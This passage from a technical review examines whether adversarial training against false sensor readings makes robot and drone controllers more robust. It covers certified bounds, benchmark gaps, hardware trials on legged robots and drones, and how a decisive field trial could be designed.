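The two-stage method isn't always stronger than the older kind of attack. Sun and colleagues also trained a Hopper controller against the two-stage method, and it scored 2,521 under a new two-stage adversary but only 1,529 under the older kind. A tester who used only the newer method would have overestimated the controller's robustness.

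Several results should make a tester suspect the adversary:

- Another random seed, reward or search method does much more harm.
- The adversary does no more harm than random errors of the same size.
- A frozen reading, a constant bias at its limit or some other handmade error does more harm than the adversary.
- The controller's score improves when the limits are looser, as WocaR's did.
- The controller's score was still falling when the adversary's training ended.

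An attack can also be weak because it ignores part of the system. *RoAd-RL* computes its attacks from the derivatives of the controller's network, then passes the altered reading through a separate defence, such as averaging the last three readings. The attack doesn't adapt to the averaging, which may be one reason such smoothing did consistently well across 192 combinations of attack and defence. A slow drift would pass through an average of three readings almost unchanged. The adversary should attack the complete system, including any filters and fault detectors.

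### What certified bounds add

A certified bound is a computed guarantee that no error within a stated limit can change the controller's action, or that none can lower its reward below a floor. It doesn't require finding the worst error. But the guarantee holds only under certain assumptions, and the limit is usually small.

Some methods use convex relaxation to check that the network ranks the same action highest for every permitted reading. Others use randomized smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to a reading many times, records the network's choices, and calculates how far the reading could shift without changing the selected action. *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) reports guaranteed distances between 0.05 and 0.11 for networks playing three Atari games. Earlier smoothed networks had a guaranteed distance of zero in seven of nine cases, but the comparison used only 100 noise samples, which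 tends to reduce the guarantee. Each guarantee covers only one decision, and the inputs were game images, so these figures don't translate directly into limits for an altimeter.

A reward floor covers a whole run. The most recent results come from Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*. Their controller adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to its own readings, which partly hides any false shift. If an adversary shifts a reading by at most ε, the probability of any outcome changes by no more than

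2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In their pole-balancing task, σ was 0.2. Suppose the controller averages 90 on a scale from 0 to 100 with this noise. For ε = 0.1, the probability of any outcome changes by at most 0.20, so the average can't fall below 70. For ε = 0.5, the guaranteed floor is only 11. Li and colleagues calculate a tighter floor from the full distribution of simulated scores, which holds with 99% confidence.

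The limit ε applies to the total error over the entire run. Li and colleagues assume the adversary puts all of the allowed error into the first reading, and they describe an earlier proof by Kumar, Levine and Feizi that reduces other adversaries to this case. When the total is measured as the square root of the summed squared errors, a constant error of just 0.0045 per step reaches ε = 0.1 over 500 steps. The controller has to work with added noise about 45 times as large as that constant error. Such a guarantee is poorly suited to drift, which adds an error at every step.

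Li and colleagues tested budgets below 1 on pole balancing, a simulated moon landing and a machine maintenance problem. Training the controller to avoid risk generally raised its certified minimum return, but too much caution lowered it again. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) notes that the certified return is usually far below the same controller's return without added noise.

Reachability analysis suits persistent errors better. It works backwards from the failure states to find every starting state from which some permitted error signal leads to failure. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, applied it to an aircraft taxiing along a runway and to a rover. The error can take any value within its limits at every moment, so a guarantee of safety covers drift, sudden jumps and frozen readings, provided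 the error stays within those limits. If the controller is simple enough for an exact calculation, the method also returns the worst error signal. For a neural network, Lin and colleagues calculate the range of commands that false readings could cause. The guarantee remains valid, but the method may reject a controller that is safe.

Adding a rate limit would make the result less pessimistic, but it would also make each sensor's current error another variable. The taxiing model has three variables, so a grid with 100 values for each has a million points. Adding the errors in sideways position and heading raises this to ten billion. Reachability methods based on verifying the network also work only for controllers with hundreds of neurons, according to *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025). The wind-farm controllers were small enough, with 256 hidden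 neurons, but a moving wake has far too many variables for such a grid.

For small problems, software can compute the margin directly. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) calculates how far the probabilities in a sensor model can deviate before a controller's expected score might fall below a chosen floor. A larger permitted deviation can never improve the worst case, so the algorithm repeatedly halves the interval that contains the answer. It can treat the deviation as fixed, like a calibration fault, or as dependent on past events. The method handles tens of thousands of discrete states, but a robot with twelve joints and ten possible angles for each would have a trillion.

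### What the benchmarks leave out

Standard benchmarks make it easier to compare controllers, but they cover correlated sensor errors poorly. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 60 tasks with errors in readings, commands and the simulated world. The example code on its *Observation Disruptor* page adds a new Gaussian or uniform random number, or a constant shift, at every step or at intervals. It adds the same number to every reading, whatever the units, much as Isaac Lab's old noise model did with its bias. The code includes no drift or rate limit.

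Gu and colleagues also used a language model to generate false sensor readings, which reduced a simulated Ant's performance more than uniform noise did. In their published prompt, they tell the model to revise the readings slightly if the reward has risen. Unlike a trained adversary, the model doesn't learn from thousands of runs which errors make this controller fail.

*RobustRLlib*, released in October 2026, has 273 settings that include noise, bias, missing readings and deliberate attacks, and users can vary their severity during an episode. They could simulate drift by gradually increasing a bias, but not by increasing the standard deviation of independent noise. In the main comparison, robust methods led standard ones by 10.3 points under the mildest disturbances and 5.1 under the strongest. Those figures combine sensor errors with changes to the machine, its commands and its surroundings,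 so they don't show how well any method handles drift.

Other benchmarks cover parts of the problem. Wisniewski and colleagues' maze has areas where the camera goes black or the laser scanner becomes noisy, so the fault persists until the robot leaves. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) tests driving with up to five failed sensors, but always leaves at least one unaffected. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) includes stuck sensors and keeps its test faults separate from those used in training, a practice control benchmarks could copy. But it models drift as a constant offset, and the models it tests only make forecasts, so their errors never affect the next reading.

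## Does the robustness carry over to real sensors?

Most of the results so far come from simulators. To conclude that adversarial training makes a real machine safer, an engineer needs evidence for three separate claims:

- Failures that an adversary finds in simulation also happen on the real machine.
- A controller hardened in simulation withstands false readings that testers inject on the real machine.
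- The hardened controller also copes better with the errors its sensors make on their own.

Evidence for one claim does not necessarily support the others. A controller may withstand every injected error and still fail when its sensors go wrong in a way the adversary never tried. A hardened robot may also cross gravel more reliably because training improved its balance, even if it handles false readings no better than before. The wind-farm study has no field test, and Liang and colleagues tested only simulated robots, so neither provides evidence about any of the three claims.

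### A simulated failure on a real robot

Shi and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether simulated failures recur on hardware. They attacked a learned controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. A team had used this controller in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics contest, and it rarely failed in the field.

The controller gets the robot's orientation from a state estimator. When Shi and colleagues compared the estimator with motion capture on a flat indoor floor, its error peaked at almost 3°, so they let the adversary falsify roll, pitch and yaw by up to 3° each. They left the joint angles alone because modern encoders measure them with negligible error. The adversary could also send false steering commands of up to 0.5 m/s forwards, backwards or sideways, and up to 0.5 radians per second for turning. The rate limit described earlier is a tenth of the maximum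 per step, so an orientation error could reach 3° in a fifth of a second.

The attack made both the simulated and the real robot fall, though an emergency stop cut in before the real one hit the ground. When Shi and colleagues scaled the orientation errors down to 2°, the robot stayed up in simulation and in the laboratory. The simulator therefore predicted both the failure and an error size at which this attack stopped working, which is better evidence than a single matching fall.

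The paper doesn't report the number of attempts. The 2° attack was also a scaled-down copy of the 3° one, so an adversary trained with a 2° limit might still topple the robot. On the real robot, the injected errors were added to the estimator's own, so the total error probably exceeded the stated limit at times.

Shi and colleagues trained separate adversaries to make the robot fall using orientation errors, false commands or small forces on the feet. None succeeded alone within its limits, but any two together did. A test that falsified only the sensor readings while the robot walked steadily forward would have missed this weakness. Sensor tests should therefore include demanding commands and physical disturbances, since an error that is harmless during steady walking may cause a fall during a sharp turn.

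The 1,000 push tests described earlier used a simpler simulated controller, so they are not evidence about sensor errors or about the real ANYmal.

The motion capture data support the 3° limit for flat indoor floors, but the estimator's errors tend to grow on rough or slippery ground. The rate limit has weaker support. Shi and colleagues chose it from field experience, and they note that real orientation errors don't often swing between positive and negative. Repeating the attack with a rate limit taken from the motion capture recordings would show whether the robot is vulnerable to errors that change as slowly as the real ones.

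### Choosing the adversary's goal

Shi and colleagues' search failed when the adversary's reward was the negative of the controller's, but worked with a reward that penalized the adversary for every step the robot survived and added smaller rewards for tilting the robot, shaking it and overloading its motors. Shi and colleagues also removed parts of this reward in turn.

| Adversary's reward | Training iterations to converge | Did the robot fall? |
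|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 240 | yes |
| Without tilt and shaking | 650 | yes |
| Without motor overload | 720 | yes |
| Without the survival penalty | 280 | no |
| Negative of the controller's reward | 320 | no |

The last row fails because the controller's reward contains many penalties for walking badly, while a fall gives it zero reward. Suppose the controller loses one point for each step it walks badly. An adversary with the opposite reward then gains a point for every step the robot keeps stumbling and stops gaining points once the robot falls, so the adversary's best strategy is to keep the robot on its feet.

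The two unsuccessful adversaries converged much sooner than two of the successful ones. A tester who saw the training curve level off after 320 iterations might conclude that the robot was safe, when the adversary had learned to do something else. Changing the weights also produced other kinds of failure, such as the robot's body hitting its own leg. A tester should run at least one search for each kind of damage that matters.

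Controllers without neural networks can have these weaknesses too. In simulation, Shi and colleagues made a conventional model-based controller for another four-legged robot fail, using the same limits on commands and orientation errors.

### Hardened controllers under injected errors

Shi and colleagues then continued training the ANYmal controller in simulation, where it had a 5% chance of facing the learned adversary instead of random disturbances. This adversary could combine orientation errors, false commands and forces on the feet. They then trained new adversaries against the hardened controller, with limits on the orientation error ranging from 0.1° to 5°. None of these adversaries made the robot fall in simulation or in real tests, even though an operator also disturbed the real robot. The original controller had failed at 3°.

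The hardening had little effect on performance in ordinary operation. On flat ground, rough ground, stairs and loose stones, it changed the average error in following speed commands by less than 0.01 m/s.

This is the strongest evidence here that hardening helps a real machine under injected errors, because it includes a re-attack. But Shi and colleagues give no trial counts, and they did not test a controller given the same extra training without the adversary. A re-attack can also fail because the search missed a weakness. In a separate simulation, they hardened a simple controller against sideways pushes in one direction, and a new adversary toppled it by pushing the other way.

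Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024), in *SpecGuard*, tested a different kind of protection on a real drone and a small ground rover. When a detector reports an attack, a second controller takes over. It estimates the vehicle's state from earlier data to limit the effect of the false sensor readings, and a learned network then steers the vehicle within limits such as a minimum altitude. They trained the network in simulation under attack, with the same state estimation in place.

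Dash and colleagues inserted the errors in software, between the sensors and the autopilot, and attacked one type of sensor at a time. Some errors were constant, and others grew or shrank gradually, similar to drift. The drone and the rover each ran 20 missions of one to three minutes, half with large, obvious errors and half with errors meant to escape detection. Neither vehicle crashed. The drone completed 90% of its missions and the rover completed all of them, with a mission counted as complete if the vehicle reached the final waypoint to within 5 m.

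Without the protection, the rover hit an obstacle beside its path five seconds after an attack on its gyroscopes began. The drone, also unprotected, gradually left its route when it received false GPS positions, and then swerved downwards. Injected errors caused these real failures, but the vehicles were running their usual autopilots and no learned adversary had chosen the errors.

With no crashes in 40 missions, the true crash rate under these attacks could still be as high as about 7.5%, by the 3/N rule from earlier. It is also unclear how much each part of the system contributed. In simulation, replacing the learned controller with the original one while keeping the state estimation cut the success rate from about 92% to 45.8%. Dash and colleagues did not repeat that comparison on the real vehicles. The hardware missions are good evidence for the combination of detector, state estimation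 and learned controller, but weaker evidence for adversarial training by itself.

### Errors that training left out

Some of the same researchers later developed a drone controller meant to handle attacks it had not trained on. In *ARMOR*, Dash, Chan and colleagues (2025) used only a simulator and left tests on real drones to future work, but their study still exposes a problem that matters for real sensors.

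ARMOR trains in two stages. In the first, an encoder network takes as input which sensor is wrong, by how much and for how long, and produces a compact description of the drone's situation for the controller. In the second, another encoder learns to produce the same description from the last 200 steps of sensor data alone. Only the second encoder would run on a real drone.

When Dash and colleagues tested attacks on five sensors, ARMOR completed 88% of its missions on average, and a controller from ordinary adversarial training completed 83%. Neither controller crashed. The gap in completed missions was much larger when they trained each controller on errors in one sensor and tested it on errors in another.

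| Errors in training | Errors in the test | Adversarial training: success / crashes | ARMOR: success / crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | gyroscope | 0% / 60% | 60% / 0% |
| Gyroscope | GPS | 5% / 70% | 70% / 5% |

In these tests the GPS errors drifted, while the gyroscope errors oscillated. A controller hardened against one had almost no protection against the other. ARMOR also did worse on unfamiliar errors. Under GPS errors that grew slowly or in small stages, it completed 81% of missions without a crash, compared with 63% for adversarial training, which had an 18% crash rate. ARMOR's access to past readings may explain much of its advantage.

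A real sensor will eventually make an error that nobody simulated. An engineer can prepare for this by leaving one kind of error out of training and using it only in the final test. If the controller handles every kind of error it trained on but fails that test, its success on those errors is a poor guide to how it will perform with real sensors.

### A hardware test of something else

A paper may report both success under sensor noise and a hardware test without having tested sensor noise on hardware. In *Roll-Drop*, Campanaro, De Martini and colleagues (2023) trained a controller for the four-legged Unitree A1 robot while randomly switching off a few of the network's internal units. This disturbed the robot's behavior during training, so the team didn't have to model the noise of each sensor.

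In simulation, the controller succeeded in 80% of trials with 25% noise in its readings, while the alternatives succeeded in fewer than 40%. A trial succeeded if the robot walked at least 1 m without falling. The noise was independent at each step and proportional to the reading, so a reading of zero had no error. A level robot therefore got a perfect tilt reading, whereas a real sensor's offset would still be present and would start to push the robot over.

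In their measured comparison on the real A1, Campanaro and colleagues lowered the stiffness of the motor control from 20 to 15 and commanded the robot to stand still. The Roll-Drop controller kept its balance, while one trained without any randomization could not stand. This shows that the Roll-Drop controller tolerated a mismatch in the motors. It doesn't show how much sensor noise either controller could withstand, because both used the robot's noisy sensors in the same test.

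### Humanoids on real terrain

Testing the third claim, about the sensors' own errors, requires a comparison without injected errors. *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports such a comparison on a Unitree G1 humanoid. This team is different from the Zhang and colleagues cited in earlier sections.

The adversary receives a fixed penalty for each time step on which it attacks, so it learns to save its attacks for when the robot is vulnerable. It rarely attacks on flat ground, but when the robot starts to climb stairs, the adversary attacks for a few time steps and the robot falls. The attacks combine false sensor readings, false motor commands and changes in motor strength. Training alternates between the adversary and the controller.

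An adversary that attacks only occasionally also does less harm to the controller's performance without disturbances. In simulation, a controller trained against an adversary that attacked at every step performed worse without disturbances than one trained with ordinary domain randomization. Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant attacks teach the robot to move too cautiously everywhere. But when the penalty for attacking was too high, the adversary hardly attacked and the controller learned little from it.

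On the real robot, they compared the hardened controller with one trained by domain randomization, with 20 trials on each terrain.

| Terrain | Domain randomization | Sparse attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

Over all terrains, the totals were 64 successes in 100 trials against 90. If the controllers were equally good and the trials independent, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 comparisons. The hardened robot also finished a 48-second dance, while the other lost its balance after 26 seconds.

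The controller trained with domain randomization failed every time under the sparse attack in simulation, but succeeded in 64% of trials on real ground. A score under attack can reveal a weakness and help rank controllers, but it doesn't predict how often a robot will fall in use.

It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from handling sensor errors. The robot builds a height map of the ground with a laser scanner, and the map often missed the thin ridges where two kinds of terrain met. The robot frequently tripped there with the ordinary controller but coped with the hardened one, which suggests that some of the improvement comes from handling sensor errors. But a robot with better balance would also recover from more trips, whatever its map showed. Because the adversary disturbed sensors and motors together, the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The attacks were also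 brief, so the result has little bearing on slow drift.

The hardened ANYmal provides similar evidence. The original controller quickly lost its balance on a wet, slippery whiteboard and on a soft mattress, while the hardened one stayed up. Slippery ground worsens the orientation estimate, but it also makes the feet slide, and training included forces on the feet to imitate slipping.

### The dancing humanoid

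*From Festival Video to the Stage* (Shehata, November 2026) compared two versions of a controller that differed only in their simulated sensor errors. Shehata taught another Unitree G1 to perform Awa Odori, a Japanese festival dance, from a video of a professional dancer. The robot follows a planned path using its own position estimate. If that estimate drifts sideways, a controller that relies on it will try to correct a false position error and may make the robot lose its balance.

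Shehata developed the controller in eleven versions and tried each on the real robot. Version 2 trained with fresh noise at every step. Version 3 continued from version 2 and added an error to the estimated position, orientation and speed, which Shehata calls estimator drift.

| | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated sensor errors | fresh noise | fresh noise and offsets |
| Score in simulation | 40.3 | 35.4 |
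| Floor in the real test | foam mat | hard floor |
| Result | finished the 43-second dance twice, with a person steadying it | stood unaided for 22 seconds, then fell |
| Logged trials | at least 2 | at least 1 |

Version 3 scored lower in simulation because it had learned to rely less on the position estimate. Its simulated position error rose to more than half a meter. On the real robot, Shehata saw version 3 chase false positions less and judged it the better controller. The simulation scores are hard to compare because each version was scored under its own noise model. Running both versions under both models would have shown how much the change reduced clean performance.

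The paper's appendix lists the simulated "drift" as a constant offset for each episode, up to 0.15 m in position, rather than actual drift. It was made with Isaac Lab's additive bias class. The usual noise model already includes this kind of episodic bias, so the comparison is evidence for training with jitter and offsets instead of jitter alone, but not for going beyond that model.

The result may still apply to drift. Training episodes lasted only ten seconds, so a slow drift would have been almost constant. The network also has no memory, so it could not learn to estimate the offset once and keep subtracting it. The simplest strategy to learn was to give less weight to the position estimate, which helps whether or not the error is constant.

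However, the hardware comparison is weak. Every version that Shehata tried on foam had trouble there, so version 2 might have done better on the hard floor. Its result is also hard to score because a person was steadying it. Version 3 had 10,000 more training iterations. Shehata also found that the software sometimes saved wrong configuration values with a controller, which made good controllers tremble and fall. From version 3 onward, the files had been checked and repaired. If version 2 ran with a faulty file, that alone could explain why it needed help.

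Later versions trained without the offsets, apparently because Shehata removed them to export a controller and did not restore them. Version 5 completed the full routine unaided three times in a row after changes to the dance reduced its leg movements. It had started from version 3's weights and may have kept some of that version's tolerance. But the easier choreography clearly made a large difference, and each change took only about two hours of training on one consumer graphics card.

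In the longest performance, which lasted 9.7 minutes, version 10 stayed upright but ended about 1.5 m behind its starting point. Shehata suspects that the estimator problem had returned and that the controller followed a slowly drifting position estimate. He proposes training it again with the offsets. That would be a cleaner test than the original comparison if a second copy got the same extra training without the offsets. The robot's calibration would also have to stay the same, because the same controller had drifted less three months earlier.

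Simulation scores were similarly misleading in *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive* (2025), which concerns a car that slides deliberately through turns. The paper reports that, in 100 simulated trials each, a controller trained with every kind of randomization succeeded 75% of the time and one trained without random disturbances to the car's motion succeeded 80% of the time. Only the first worked on the real car. The five-point difference could easily be chance, but anyone choosing by simulation score would have picked the controller that failed.

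### When adversarial training made robots worse

Not every attempt has helped. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, built a small carrier robot that follows a person from about one meter away. One network uses a camera to recognize the gestures that start and stop the robot. Another turns laser scanner readings into motor commands. Both learned from labeled examples, not by trial and error.

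Networks with standard training performed best on the real robot, although adversarial patterns could make it crash. Networks trained to resist such patterns were provably safe against them but did significantly worse in ordinary use, and their performance fell further as the guarantee became stricter.

Lechner and colleagues explain this with a theorem about where a network's errors occur. Training forces the error below a set bound for all inputs in certain protected regions. If the network's ordinary training error stays above that bound, its expected error is at least as large outside those regions as inside them. Most of this conclusion follows from the assumption about ordinary training error. The theorem wouldn't apply to a network with enough capacity and data to keep both errors below the bound.

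In a follow-up, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) trained 456 models on three tasks to test whether newer methods had solved the problem. Larger networks, a newer type of image network and better training procedures each helped a little, and combining them helped most. But the loss of ordinary accuracy still outweighed the gain in robustness by about a factor of ten.

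One task was steering a car from camera images in a simulator. The adversary could change each pixel by up to about 4%, which people barely notice. Networks trained against the strongest of these attacks could not drive safely even in the summer and winter conditions they had trained on. No adversarially trained network could handle autumn or night. Training against tiny pixel changes did not prepare the networks for changes of season or light, which are ordinary disturbances for a camera.

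Differences between the experiments could explain why these results seem to contradict those from ANYmal and the G1. The driving study applied its attacks throughout training, whereas Shi and colleagues used the adversary in only 5% of cases and Zhang and colleagues penalized theirs for attacking too often. The walking robots also learned by acting in a simulator, so they could practise recovering after a false reading put them off balance. The driving networks got no such practice because they learned to match a label for each image.

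The choice of errors probably matters too. ANYmal's estimator does produce orientation errors of 3°, while a camera seldom produces the pixel patterns that a gradient attack finds. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. Until one does, an engineer with a camera-based controller should give the negative results more weight than the success of the walking robots.

### What a decisive field trial would compare

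None of these studies shows how much of a hardened robot's advantage comes from coping with sensor errors. A trial could measure this by giving the robot accurate readings, for example from motion capture, in some runs, without telling the operator which controller or readings are in use. The table shows invented results for 100 runs in each condition.

| Controller | Falls with the robot's own sensors | Falls with accurate readings |
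|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 20 | 10 |
| Hardened | 8 | 6 |

With its own sensors, the hardened robot falls 12 fewer times than the unhardened one. With accurate readings, it still falls four fewer times, so hardening must have improved something besides its handling of sensor errors, such as its balance. The remaining reduction of eight falls comes from coping better with sensor errors.

The trial should include a third controller, trained with random drift and shared errors that match recordings from the robot. Without it, the engineer can't tell whether the adversary was necessary or more realistic random errors would have worked just as well. All three controllers should get the same amount of training and tuning.

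Each method also needs several training runs with different random seeds, so that it isn't credited for one lucky run. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) describes such a comparison on a real humanoid called TOCABI, although the study did not concern sensor errors. On a soft gym mat 6 cm thick, the robot fell with every controller trained using ordinary domain randomization, but succeeded with every controller trained using a method that disturbed the joint torques.

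Before the trial, it is worth checking that the controller uses the sensor at all. If setting the sensor's readings to zero makes no difference, testing the controller with errors in them is pointless. *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (2026) describes a simple check for the Mini Pupper 2, an inexpensive four-legged robot. The researchers added increasing noise to the simulated joint readings and compared the gait with the one produced when those readings were set to zero. At a standard deviation of about 0.2 radians (11°), the noisy readings were no better than zeros. The researchers then compared this threshold with the noise of the real joints.

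Testers should run the controllers in random order, using the same robot, floor and calibration for all of them. The runs should include cold starts, long periods of operation and slippery ground, when large errors are more likely. Testers should also measure the sensor errors throughout by comparing the estimates with an accurate reference. If the estimator is never off by more than 1° during the trial, a lack of falls is no evidence that the robot can handle an error of 3°.

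The number of runs needed depends on how often the robot falls. About 21 runs per controller give an 80% chance of detecting a statistically significant improvement as large as the one on the G1's stairs, from 45% to 85% success. Detecting a drop in falls from 10% to 5% takes about 430 runs per controller. Testing whether the improvement differs with and without accurate readings takes roughly four times as many runs in total as comparing two controllers, for an effect of the same size.

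Few laboratories could record that many falls. They could instead measure how far the robot tilts or strays from its path, which is informative even when it stays upright. Replaying large recorded errors through the robot's software would also produce more failures per hour. Those runs belong in a separate group, though, because they test injected errors rather than the sensors' errors during the run.
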